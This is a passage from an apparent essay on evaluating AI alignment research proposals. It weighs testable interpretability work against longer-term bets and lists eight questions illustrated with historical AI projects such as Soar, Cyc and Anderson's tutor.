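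The two camps are closer in practice than their titles suggest. Nanda's team calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't want it to stop, and Gao wants frequent measurement. For the next few years, I expect most money to do more good in work that can be tested on current models, with a share reserved for ideas that can't yet be tested but come with a clear account of what would test them. The history of the 1990s gives some support for reserving that share, because neural networks looked unpromising for long periods, but less for funding every neglected idea, since most ideas neglected then still are.

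### Questions for a proposal

Someone evaluating an alignment proposal can ask these questions now, without knowing how the field will turn out:

1. What result would make you give up the central claim, and could anyone obtain it soon? After O'Brien and Opie had defended their theory of consciousness against its critics, it was hard to name any such result.
2. If the central claim fails, what will other people still be able to use? Newell's unified theory is unproven, but later designers still adopted Soar's decision cycle.
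3. What is the simplest method that might do the same job, and have you tried it? Franklin never compared IDA with a simpler program that used the same scoring formula.
4. Could your measure improve while the real goal gets no closer? De Garis's target of a billion artificial neurons was a measure of this kind.
5. What should more computing power do for the project, and why? It made neural networks far more capable, but it did little for the complexity of evolved creatures after Sims.
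6. What should you have achieved, and by when? Lenat's timetable for Cyc at least let outsiders ask in the mid-1990s whether the plan was working.
7. What do you need that only other people can supply? Connectionists needed parallel hardware and had no influence over the video game industry that eventually supplied it.
8. If the method works, will people use it as you intend? Anderson's algebra tutor estimated what each student had mastered, but in many classrooms students moved on regardless. A safety monitor could meet the same fate if it is expensive, and Nanda warns that one that doubled the cost of running Gemini would double the budget Google needs for it.
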